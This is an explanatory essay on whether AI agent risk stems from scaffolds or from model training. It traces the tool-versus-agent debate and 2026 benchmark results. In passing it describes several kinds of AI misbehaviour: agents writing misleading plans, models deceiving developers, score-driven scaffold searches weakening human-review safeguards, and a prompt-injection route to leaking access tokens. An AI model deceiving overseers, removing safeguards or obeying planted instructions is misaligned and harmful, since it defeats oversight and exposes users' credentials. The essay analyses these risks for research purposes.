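# Scaffolds or model capabilities: which drives the risk from AI agents

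## Tool AI, agent AI and scaffolds

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and adjusting to their results. Most agents today consist of a language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and outputs more text, and a scaffold, also called a harness or wrapper. The scaffold is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and determines when to call it again. People who worry about such agents disagree about whether the danger comes from the scaffold, which a competent programmer can write in an afternoon, or from the model and what its developers trained into it. The disagreement predates today's language models and grew out of an argument in 2011 and 2012 about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent.

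### The parts of an agent

To make a language model, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which assigns outputs a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. End-to-end agentic training is reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks, with rewards for the outcome instead of each step. An agent's underlying model is the trained model inside it, including all post-training. Participants in this debate often call that a "base model" too, although a base model in the strict sense has had no post-training.

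The simplest scaffold is a loop of a few lines:

```
history = task + description of the tools
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    if output is a final answer: stop
    result = run(output)
    history = history + output + result
```

Suppose a user asks how many entries in a sales file mention a refund, and the scaffold offers the model one tool, a command line. The scaffold sends the model the question and a description of the tool. The model outputs a command to count the lines containing "refund" in a file named sales.csv. The output is only text, so nothing happens until the scaffold recognizes it as a command and runs it. The command fails because no file has that name. The scaffold adds the command and the error to the history and calls the model again. With the error now in its input, the model outputs a command to list the contents of the folder. The scaffold runs it, and the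 listing includes a file named sales_2026.csv. On the third call, the model outputs the counting command with the corrected file name, and the scaffold runs it and gets 41. On the fourth call, the model outputs a sentence giving that number, and the loop ends.

Without the scaffold, the work would have stopped at a command with the wrong file name. But if the model hadn't been able to understand the error message, the scaffold would have kept running the same failing command until someone switched it off.

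The claim that the scaffold or the model "drives the risk" can mean several things. One meaning concerns what the agent is able to do, such as recover from the missing file. Researchers use the word elicitation for the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning, and overhang for ability that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. If the overhang is large, a new scaffold could suddenly make an old model dangerous.

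It can also be a claim about disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. A model that cannot find the file might admit failure or invent a number, and one with a command line can delete files as well as list them. Knowing that an agent can do these things is not enough to predict how often it will.

The claim can instead be about who can build the agent. Anybody can copy the loop above, but few organizations can train a leading model, so access depends largely on how developers offer their models. A developer that sells use of its model as a service can watch for misuse and cut users off. If it releases open weights (the model's parameters), anyone can download, run and modify them.

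### Karnofsky's separable last step

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began discussing the Singularity Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of AI safety work. The institute was a charity whose staff expected a machine far more intelligent than people to pursue some goal of its own, and believed human survival depended on getting that goal right. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky describes a different kind of machine, modeled on Google Maps. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome by how well it fits what the user wants, and keeps the action with the highest score. Its last line is a function called "report", which displays that action before the program ends.

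A year later, Karnofsky (2012) developed the sketch into a general distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A tool calculates which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D, and summarizes the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. He considered tools much safer. The step that displays the summary includes no instruction to maximize anything, so he saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive.

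This anticipates the view that a wrapper turns a model into an agent. If a tool and an agent do the same calculation, the difference between them is a line of code that comes after it, and anyone who can edit that line can turn the tool into an agent. Similarly, a chat window shows the counting command from the example to a person, who can run or ignore it, while a scaffold runs the command itself.

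Tallinn saw this in 2011 and found it alarming. He thought a pure question-answering system was unstable because someone would only need to connect a "trivial 'master' program" to it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the system which data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether adding such a main loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky worried more about who had access to the machine than about its disposition, because someone might use a perfectly obedient tool to gain control of the world.

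Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, doubted that the last step can be separated so cleanly. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that a good planner needs models of the world and the user, and a way of searching through plans, whether or not it acts. Reporting a plan is also hard. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, which no person can read. A tool must therefore select an explanation by some criterion that involves what the user will come to believe, and selecting outputs for their effect on a person is already close to acting. The short forum post *Tools want to become agents* goes further, arguing that the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because a capable tool is itself an especially effective resource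 for its owner. One skeptic in the comments observed that Google Maps, when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu.

These objections are strongest against a planner that searches widely over consequences and weak against a route finder. A language model does not closely resemble either one. It has no list of all possible actions and no explicit parameter P, and its output is a continuation of a text. Karnofsky's separation between an output and its execution still applies, however, and the scaffold connects the two.

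### Gwern's case that tools become agents

Karnofsky acknowledged that some people might race to build agents to gain power, but he thought the remedy was security measures to stop them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern, treats competition as central. It makes two arguments for why people will end up with agents even if they would prefer tools.

The economic argument is that a human in the loop becomes the bottleneck as the machine gets faster, so the machine's owner gains more by removing the human. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time each decision takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s), which never exceeds 1/h however large s grows. Gwern's example is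 a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 seconds, and even an infinitely fast program would only cut it to five. Removing the person and keeping the tenfold faster program cuts it to half a second, which is twenty times as fast as the original process.

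Gwern adds that people also make errors. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked from the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, that the opposing program could exploit. Customers also mostly want a result, such as reaching their destination, rather than advice on how to get it.

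The strength of this argument depends on h. It is very strong in high-frequency trading. In a laboratory where each experiment runs for a week, one minute of human approval caps the speed-up at about ten thousand times, and nobody would remove the human to save that minute. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures, such as the hacking of a whole drone fleet, may slow or stop the move to agents in some areas, though the pressure to make that move remains.

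The intelligence argument is less obvious, and Gwern considers it the more important of the two. It holds that agents will be better than tools even at the things tools are for, such as prediction and classification, because learning and reasoning are themselves full of choices. A system that can learn to choose well among actions can apply the skill to its own computation, its own training and its own data. Gwern sorts these choices by level:

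| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which parts of the input to process, for how long, with what outside memory | Attention mechanisms; spending more steps on harder problems |
| Training | Which samples to learn from, how large a change to make | A learned schedule for the learning rate |
| Data | Which new examples to ask for | Active learning |
| Design | The network's settings and architecture | Automated architecture search |
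| Environment | Which experiments or moves to try | Adaptive trials; reinforcement learning |

A system that acts by choosing its own data can learn from far fewer labels than one given random examples. In a toy problem, a system must find an unknown cutoff on a line from 0 to 1, where every item below the cutoff is labeled "no" and every item above it "yes". With randomly drawn examples, locating the cutoff to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, or roughly a hundred for a precision of 0.01. A system that can choose which points to have labeled will ask about the middle of the range still in doubt, halving that range with each label. It needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, or seven for the same precision.

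Gwern's example for the environment level is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves in a database of online games, so at that stage it was a tool in Gwern's sense. Then it played against itself, with victory as the reward. Self-play took it from professional level to well above any human, partly because it could explore positions that never occur in the human games. Networks trained only on human games can make serious mistakes when an opponent plays a sequence of moves so poor that no human in the data tried it.

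Go, however, has exact rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Karnofsky had made this point to Tallinn years before, writing that trial and error can produce a superhuman chess program, but that using it to produce a general intelligence would seem to require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. The AlphaGo example shows what learning by action can add where practice is easy, but not how much of the world allows such practice.

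Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always restrict itself to communicating, which makes it a tool, so the best strategy open to an agent is at least as good as the best one open to a tool, and better where actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless and, where they are useful, a horizon long enough for the gains to outweigh the losses from exploring. Gwern grants that a reader might accept all this and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. The proof compares the best attainable performance of each kind, not what a developer with a fixed budget will get, and Gwern admits that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computation in training. The claim that agents do better in practice therefore depends on the examples.

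The two arguments lead to different predictions about where agency will come from. If the economic argument is right, a business that wants the human out of the loop can connect an existing predictor's outputs to something that executes them, and get the benefit without changing the model. The intelligence argument implies that developers will reward models for acting well while they learn, because a wrapper added after training comes too late if acting is what makes a system smarter. Gwern's later essay *Guardian Angel* repeats the slogan "tool AIs want to be agent AIs" and calls it economic reality.

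Gwern's intelligence argument is about ability. Whether training of that kind also instills a disposition to pursue goals is a separate and disputed question. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to get "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats skill at long tasks and "wanting" as more or less the same thing. One commenter there found this unclear because, in an argument similar to Karnofsky's, a system may be very good at answering which action would maximize X without wanting X. The test is whether its answers still lean toward X when someone asks about Y.

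### Forklifts, services and imitation

The best-known language models before 2023 were trained mostly on static text, which seems to count against the intelligence argument. The computer scientist Boaz Barak bases a reply on this fact in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), which compares intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to count strength as a property of the whole system. Barak sees a model trained to predict text as a forklift for thinking. It has no goals, and any agent can use it, whether a person or another AI.

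In a reply to Gwern in the comments, Barak accepts almost all of the economic argument that agents are useful, people will build them, and humans need not always be in the loop. He disagrees about where the agents' intelligence comes from. He argues that developers cannot run trillions of training steps if the model has to act and wait for a reward at each one, so most of the training must be prediction on fixed data. He put that share at 99.9 percent of the computation for a model like GPT-3.5, with the rest going to a light "adapter" that makes it a usable chatbot. If many agents can use the same underlying model, Barak expects a world of many competing agents rather than one dominated by a single AI, though he does not claim that this would be safer.

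Barak is persuasive about where the knowledge in those models came from, but the share of computation used in a stage of training doesn't measure how much that stage contributes to agency. The last tenth of a percent could still turn a text predictor into something that sees tasks through. The figure also describes the models of 2023, and developers have since greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

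Eric Drexler, an engineer, challenged the economic argument in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task. Gwern summarizes the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency and the spread of reinforcement learning. Amdahl's law does not refute this, because services can pass results to one another at machine speed with no person in between. Drexler can therefore accept removing the human bottleneck and still deny that anyone needs a single system with an open-ended goal. His claim that the tools will be narrow is weaker. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the tasks in a modern economy are too many and too changeable for special-purpose software to cover them all. Bostrom has turned out to be closer to right,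 since companies now use one general model for translation, programming and search. Drexler's idea of bounded tasks has held up better, since many scaffolds give a general model one limited job and a short list of tools.

Barak's view of AI as a forklift and Karnofsky's view of AI as a tool both assume that a system trained only to predict has no agency. Under the forum post *AGI isn't just a technology*, a skeptic wrote that language models show a surprising lack of agency, which AI risk theorists had failed to foresee. A commenter replied that they show an enormous amount. The commenter argued that models learn from text written by people, who pursue goals, so a network that predicts the text well has to reproduce planning and goal-directed behavior. This is called behavioral cloning, which means learning to act by copying the recorded behavior of agents. As evidence, the commenter noted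 that in June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening its models to outside programmers, someone had connected one to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Gwern's essay makes the same point in an aside, saying that the danger of agent-like planning inside tools seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents.

If this is right, part of an agent's agency is already in the base model before any reinforcement learning or scaffolding. It is an overhang, an unused capability that a scaffold brings out. The skeptic replied that models use the tools people give them but show no drive to change the world. That objection is about disposition, so evidence that models can write plans does not answer it.

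The public got its first good look at scaffolded agents in the spring of 2023, when the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop much like the one above. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* described this kind of software as "garbage python code wrapped around an API" and was worried that it worked even a little. Within weeks, an anonymous user set up a version named ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about its plans on Twitter, but got no further.

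## Whether agency comes from the wrapper or from training

Auto-GPT was a poor agent. To get a better one, programmers could write a better scaffold around the same model, or developers could train the model itself on long tasks. In 2023 the choice seemed to matter for safety as well as performance, because people can read a scaffold's code and the messages that pass through it, but nobody can reliably read a goal from a neural network's parameters.

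### Three sources of agency

That year Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studies the long-term effects of AI, asked where an agent's agency could come from if the language model inside it is only a text predictor. One possibility is imitation, or behavioral cloning, in which a prompt leads the model to predict what a person pursuing a goal would do next. Cotton-Barratt considered this mostly a side issue, because an agent that a model imitates by accident is unlikely to be very competent or to understand its real situation well.

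Agency can also come from selection. If developers fine-tune a model and keep whatever succeeds at a task, they will tend to favor agency, since it helps with almost any task. Cotton-Barratt found this frightening because the developers would probably not understand the goals they had selected for.

The remaining possibility is that a programmer builds the agency into the scaffold. One prompt states a goal and asks the model for a plan, and the scaffold turns each step of the plan into a new prompt. Cotton-Barratt preferred this route because the goal is written down. Each subgoal is too, since one part of the scaffold has to pass it to another, so people can read and change them all. Suppose a company tells such an agent to reduce refunds, and one step of its plan is to make the refund form harder to find. A reviewer can delete that step before the scaffold acts on it. If a network had instead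 learned the same tactic from training on refund figures, the reviewer might not notice until after it had moved the form.

The model that writes each line is still opaque. Cotton-Barratt hoped that the process behind a single message would be much less like an agent than the whole system. He also recognized that a system whose agency came from both the scaffold and fine-tuning could be worse than it looked. If fine-tuning had already produced an agent with its own goals, that agent might have reason to write misleading plans into the readable scaffold. He therefore advised developers to fine-tune for local virtues, such as truthful answers, and not for success at open-ended real-world tasks.

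Cotton-Barratt did not think the underlying model limits what a scaffold can achieve. In principle, the scaffold could contain a complete AI program of the old, hand-written kind, with the language model contributing almost nothing, though he granted that this would be wildly impractical.

### Christiano's case for readable steps

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped set up a team testing models for dangerous abilities, made a related argument in the summer of 2023. An agent like Auto-GPT pursues a goal by repeatedly taking steps that a person would consider sensible. Because the model predicts at each step what people would do, the agent tends to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score, so there is no score for the agent to game. This last advantage holds only if developers don't reward the agent for outcomes.

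Christiano also argued that if a good scaffold can get the work of a strong model out of several calls to a weaker one, the world will reach any given level of AI ability with weaker models. He thought the world would be safer, at the same level of ability, if more of that ability came from the scaffold and less from the size of the model. His reason was that the danger of a model deceiving its developers grows with the complexity of whatever they optimize as a single unit, so many small parts with human-designed connections between them should be safer than one large part.

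Christiano also argued that if companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on scaffolds, cheap improvements to scaffolds will pile up until someone has a reason to make them all at once. Making them early reduces this overhang. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because people will then be doing more useful work on the risks. By these estimates, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. If the slowdown were 0.9 days, the later gain would be worth 1.8 of today's days, and if it were 0, there would be no gain. These estimates matter only if scaffolds can add a lot to what models do.

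The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini similarly argued that language agents lower the chance of an existential catastrophe because their beliefs, desires and plans are written in plain language. Designers can state a goal directly instead of expressing it as a reward and hoping that training instills the right one.

These arguments are all about which route would be safer, not whether developers would take it. The best-known reason to doubt that they would predates language model agents.

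### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back on seventy years of AI research and observed that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their agents. He wrote that this always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". He argued that the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of growing amounts of computation.

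Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. In chess, massive search won out in 1997 over attempts to program human understanding of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The argument of *The Bitter Lesson* extends easily to scaffolds, although the essay does not discuss them. A scaffold that makes a model plan, then draft, then criticize its draft contains a programmer's theory of how to think. If agents follow the pattern of chess and Go, such a scaffold will help for a while, but a model that has learned by trial and error how to go about the task will eventually do better.

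Sutton's argument does not count against every part of a scaffold. He names search alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with more computation, and a scaffold that runs a model a thousand times and keeps the best result is doing a kind of search. His argument is also about built-in knowledge, and a command line has no theory of how to think built into it, so the argument does not imply that agents will stop needing command lines.

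Cotton-Barratt took the objection seriously and answered that developers could use computation to search only among scaffolds that people can read, and might accept some loss of efficiency in return. Christiano agreed that the bitter lesson would apply strongly to systems that developers optimize end to end, but he doubted that this kind of optimization would add very much.

### Habryka's prediction

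Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano's forecast. He pointed out that Auto-GPT did not really work, and he knew of hardly any task where splitting a problem among several calls to a model beat a single well-written prompt. Human feedback already rewarded models for short answers, which he thought pushed their planning out of the text and into the network. He expected developers to train agents with reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, because that was probably the fastest way to make them capable. Agents trained this way would be hard to inspect, and he considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop.

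Christiano replied that the evidence so far favored readable steps. Models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, and even better when they also had tools, and he was willing to bet that these gaps would widen. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than the difference made by the human-feedback training that turns a base model into a helpful chatbot.

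Christiano was open to training. He thought the obvious plan was to get better answers by having the model write out its reasoning and break problems into parts, and then train it to produce such answers directly. The training could reward each step by how an overseer judged it, regardless of what happened when the agent carried it out. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether developers would reward steps that people approve of or results that a grader can measure.

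Another participant took a middle position, citing Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by having a language model write code to control the game. Experiments that removed parts of Voyager's scaffold one at a time had shown that those parts mattered. The participant argued that training an agent end to end might well produce a better player, but that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody will first build an ugly scaffold that works passably. Training would mostly close the gap later. Habryka accepted the example but wondered whether it reflected differences in access to the models. Outsiders write scaffolds because they cannot retrain the models, whereas a company like OpenAI would do a lot of reinforcement learning and add a simple scaffold at the end.

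### What developers did

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI says it trained the system with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to its safety documentation, these ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended assignments with a marking scheme, and another model graded the responses. The model learned from this training to search, click, scroll, run calculations and combine what it found.

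Two leaders of the project, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, explained the choice on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents as a graph of operations. A person laid out the overall sequence, and a language model made the choices at some points in it. These agents were quick to prototype but soon failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation they would face. The models were also mediocre at these choices, because they had been trained only on tasks that looked similar, not on the tasks themselves. Fulford did not think anyone could write a script as flexible as the trained model, which changes its search strategy based on what it has just read.

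This is close to what Habryka had described, although it comes from two people promoting their own product. Fulford credited both the browsing training and the strength of o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI started from, and the interview does not separate their effects.

Later work supports them on the main point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 report on agents that work across several organizations, says that a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and attributes much of current agents' ability to reinforcement learning at the companies that train the models. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found that a strong model gains a great deal from being able to run its code and see the results, but gains nothing significant from more elaborate scaffolding.

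Habryka was therefore right about the direction of training, as was Gwern's earlier essay. Christiano's guess of a marginal difference looks wrong, but his bet on tools has done much better. The middle position best describes the order of events, in which crude scaffolds appeared in 2023 and trained agents followed within two years. Models in late 2026 still write out much of their reasoning in readable language, but it is an incomplete and increasingly unreliable guide to how they reach their answers.

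### The parts that training absorbs

Developers' accounts of what they have removed from their scaffolds and what they have kept suggest that some parts become unnecessary as training supplies more of the agency, but others do not.

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a scaffold for building complete applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An earlier version of the scaffold therefore cleared the window from time to time and started a new session with notes on the state of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineer dropped the resets. The scaffold also divided the work into "sprints" of one feature each. The engineer removed these with Opus 4.6, which worked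 coherently for over two hours without them.

Two other parts stayed, a planner and an evaluator. The planner expanded a one-sentence request into a full specification, because without it the model began building at once and produced a simpler application. The evaluator, a separate agent, clicked through the finished program and reported faults. In a music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. But on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator had become a needless expense. The engineer concluded that as models improve, there is still as much room for useful scaffolds, but on harder tasks.

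The code of public scaffolds has changed in a similar way. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) compares three of them and their change histories. DeepAgents began with a lot of built-in guidance, but its maintainers have since retired its standing prompt and removed planning from the default setup. Pi was deliberately minimal at first. Its main loop still fits in 796 lines, but the code around it has grown to about 146,000 lines, including a system for resuming work after a crash. Dai chose the three scaffolds for their contrasting philosophies, and one reuses code from another, so they don't establish the pattern for the whole field.

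*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) offers a rule that fits most of these cases. Scaffold parts that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while the need for parts that provide structure, such as separate roles for different agents, does not obviously depend on how strong the model is.

Tools are the clearest example of something training cannot absorb. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that improvements to a scaffold normally stay outside the model and are lost when someone runs the model in a different scaffold. Developers can try to move these improvements into the model through harness distillation, which trains the model to behave as it did in the specialized scaffold and then discards that scaffold. This is a version of the plan Christiano described. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)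 explains how the simplest form of distillation fails. Researchers fine-tuned a model on records of its work with special tools and then ran it in a scaffold without them. The model had learned to rely on the tools, so it kept calling them until it ran out of turns, and its score on a chemistry task remained at 12 percent.

A scaffold can give a model storage for memories, but using it well depends on the model's own skill. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models that played Pokémon with the same kind of file storage for notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town, and two of its 31 files held almost the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. The newer model, Opus 4.6, had ten files in organized folders, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

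Permissions are different because their purpose is to limit the agent. Tobin is enthusiastic about training, but he said that if a model must never touch a certain database, the rule belongs in human-written code. A developer can train a model to follow such a rule, but the model may still break it in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran the model's code in the same container as the passwords and access tokens for other services. To expose them, an attacker who planted instructions in a document only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic could have given the tokens narrower powers, but that would have meant relying on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, it moved the tokens to where the model's code cannot reach them.

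Cotton-Barratt wanted agency in the scaffold because people could then read and edit the agent's goals and plans, but developers have begun to hand planning over to the model. The parts of the scaffold most likely to last mostly determine what an agent can reach and what records it leaves. They are valuable for safety, but a log of actions doesn't necessarily show what the agent was trying to do.

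### Scaffolds that models write

In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent rather than a person writes the scaffold, which contradicts another assumption behind the division between scaffold and model. The agent has access to a folder with the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold tried so far. It looks for the causes of failures and writes a new version, which the system tests and adds to the folder. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts a second loop around a similar process to improve the method of improving scaffolds as well. It presents this as a way to do without the human experts who now adapt scaffolds to each new field.

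One model can write the scaffold that another model runs in. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), an agent studies the failures of a smaller, cheaper model and adds tools or instructions until the smaller model can do the job. This uses a weaker model, as Christiano wanted, but some of the ability may now come from the model that designed the scaffold. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which a model with fixed parameters improves its own scaffold. The model groups its failures by type, proposes small changes, and keeps a change only if performance does not get worse, including on tasks it did not use to find the problem.

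The same review describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs that select every action with no further calls to a language model. This comes close to Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment about a scaffold that does all the work. The finished agent contains no model, but its agency plainly came from one, so it would make little sense to credit the wrapper just because the result is ordinary code.

Cotton-Barratt thought it was probably fine to select scaffolds automatically for good performance across a wide variety of tasks. He was more worried about a long search for the best scaffold on one fixed task, because it could produce a system that pursues the task in ways its written messages do not reveal. *Meta-Harness* uses selection of this general kind, searching for the scaffold with the highest expected reward. Habryka had expected such selection to act on the network, but here it acts on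 the scaffold's code. People can still read that code, but *Meta-Harness* notes that a small change to how a scaffold stores or retrieves information can alter an agent's behavior many steps later.

The search may also extend to the limits on the agent. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission levels and human review, along with prompts and memory, among the parts of a scaffold that developers can measure and revise. A review step takes time and sometimes blocks an action that would have raised the score. A program that optimizes only for the score may therefore weaken such safeguards, unless the people running the search put them out of its reach or count their removal as a failure.

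## What tests of models and scaffolds show

Researchers have tested the same model in different scaffolds and different models in the same scaffold. Some attribute most of an agent's performance to the scaffold, and others attribute almost none of it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from which models and scaffolds they compared.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each attempt the same tasks in a thin scaffold and a rich one, with these invented scores:

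| | Thin scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model | 50% | 80% |

Starting from the weak model in the thin scaffold, switching to the better model adds 40 points, switching to the better scaffold adds 20, and switching both adds 70. The extra 10 points appear only when both change. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the scores don't determine how to divide the credit for it between the model and the scaffold.

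Whether the strong model gains more from the rich scaffold than the weak model depends on the measure. The strong model gains more points, but its score rises by 60 percent while the weak model's triples. The rich scaffold improves both models' odds of success (successes per failure) about equally, multiplying the weak model's by 3.9 and the strong model's by 4.

Many studies report the share of the variance, or spread, in scores that is associated with each factor. Here the model accounts for 76 percent, the scaffold for 23 percent and the interaction for 1 percent. If the weak model were replaced with one that scores 48 percent in the thin scaffold and 78 percent in the rich one, the rich scaffold would still add 30 points to each model. But its share of the variance would rise to more than 99 percent, because the models would hardly differ. Comparing two nearly identical scaffolds would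 likewise make the model look dominant.

### Why benchmark results conflict

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three models chosen for being close together on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in software projects. The thinnest scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or compress a long history. The richest did both, checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model moved them by at most 5. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The paper limits its thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability, and does not present the ratio as universal.

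In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They tested GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025 and the open-weights model GPT-OSS-120b on scientific tasks, using two simple scaffolds. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. This result is compatible with the previous one because the models differed widely while the scaffolds were similar.

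*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) is a more varied comparison, covering five open-weights models in five widely used scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance, which falls between the earlier results and is close to the share in the first invented example.

Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, seem harder to reconcile. In February 2026 the evaluation group METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes with about 50 percent success. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold, a simple loop, in 50.7 percent of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat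 METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR wondered whether Claude Code had run out of its token allowance, but quadrupling the allowance barely changed the result.

On CORE-Bench, by contrast, Claude Code nearly doubled the same model's score. This benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. It is part of a project that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which runs many models in standard scaffolds to make them comparable. The project's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores:

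| Model | CORE-Agent, the project's scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code reached 95 percent. Judged only by its score with CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 would have looked worse than Opus 4.1. The team was unsure why the gap between the two scaffolds was so large. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. If tuning is the reason, the model's training and the scaffold are not separate causes of the gap.

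The two results are consistent if METR's scaffolds already worked well with Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent did not. Replacing a scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance if the old one was hindering it, but otherwise adds little. This explanation also agrees with what Brilliantov and colleagues found about elaborate scaffolds for strong models.

More capable models don't always depend less on the scaffold, however. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that they would. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Claude model tested, scored 56 percent in a simple loop and 84 percent in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study. GPT-5.5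 varied by only 6 points. The prediction held among the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for Opus.

The 28-point gap does not isolate the effect of structure. It excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools.

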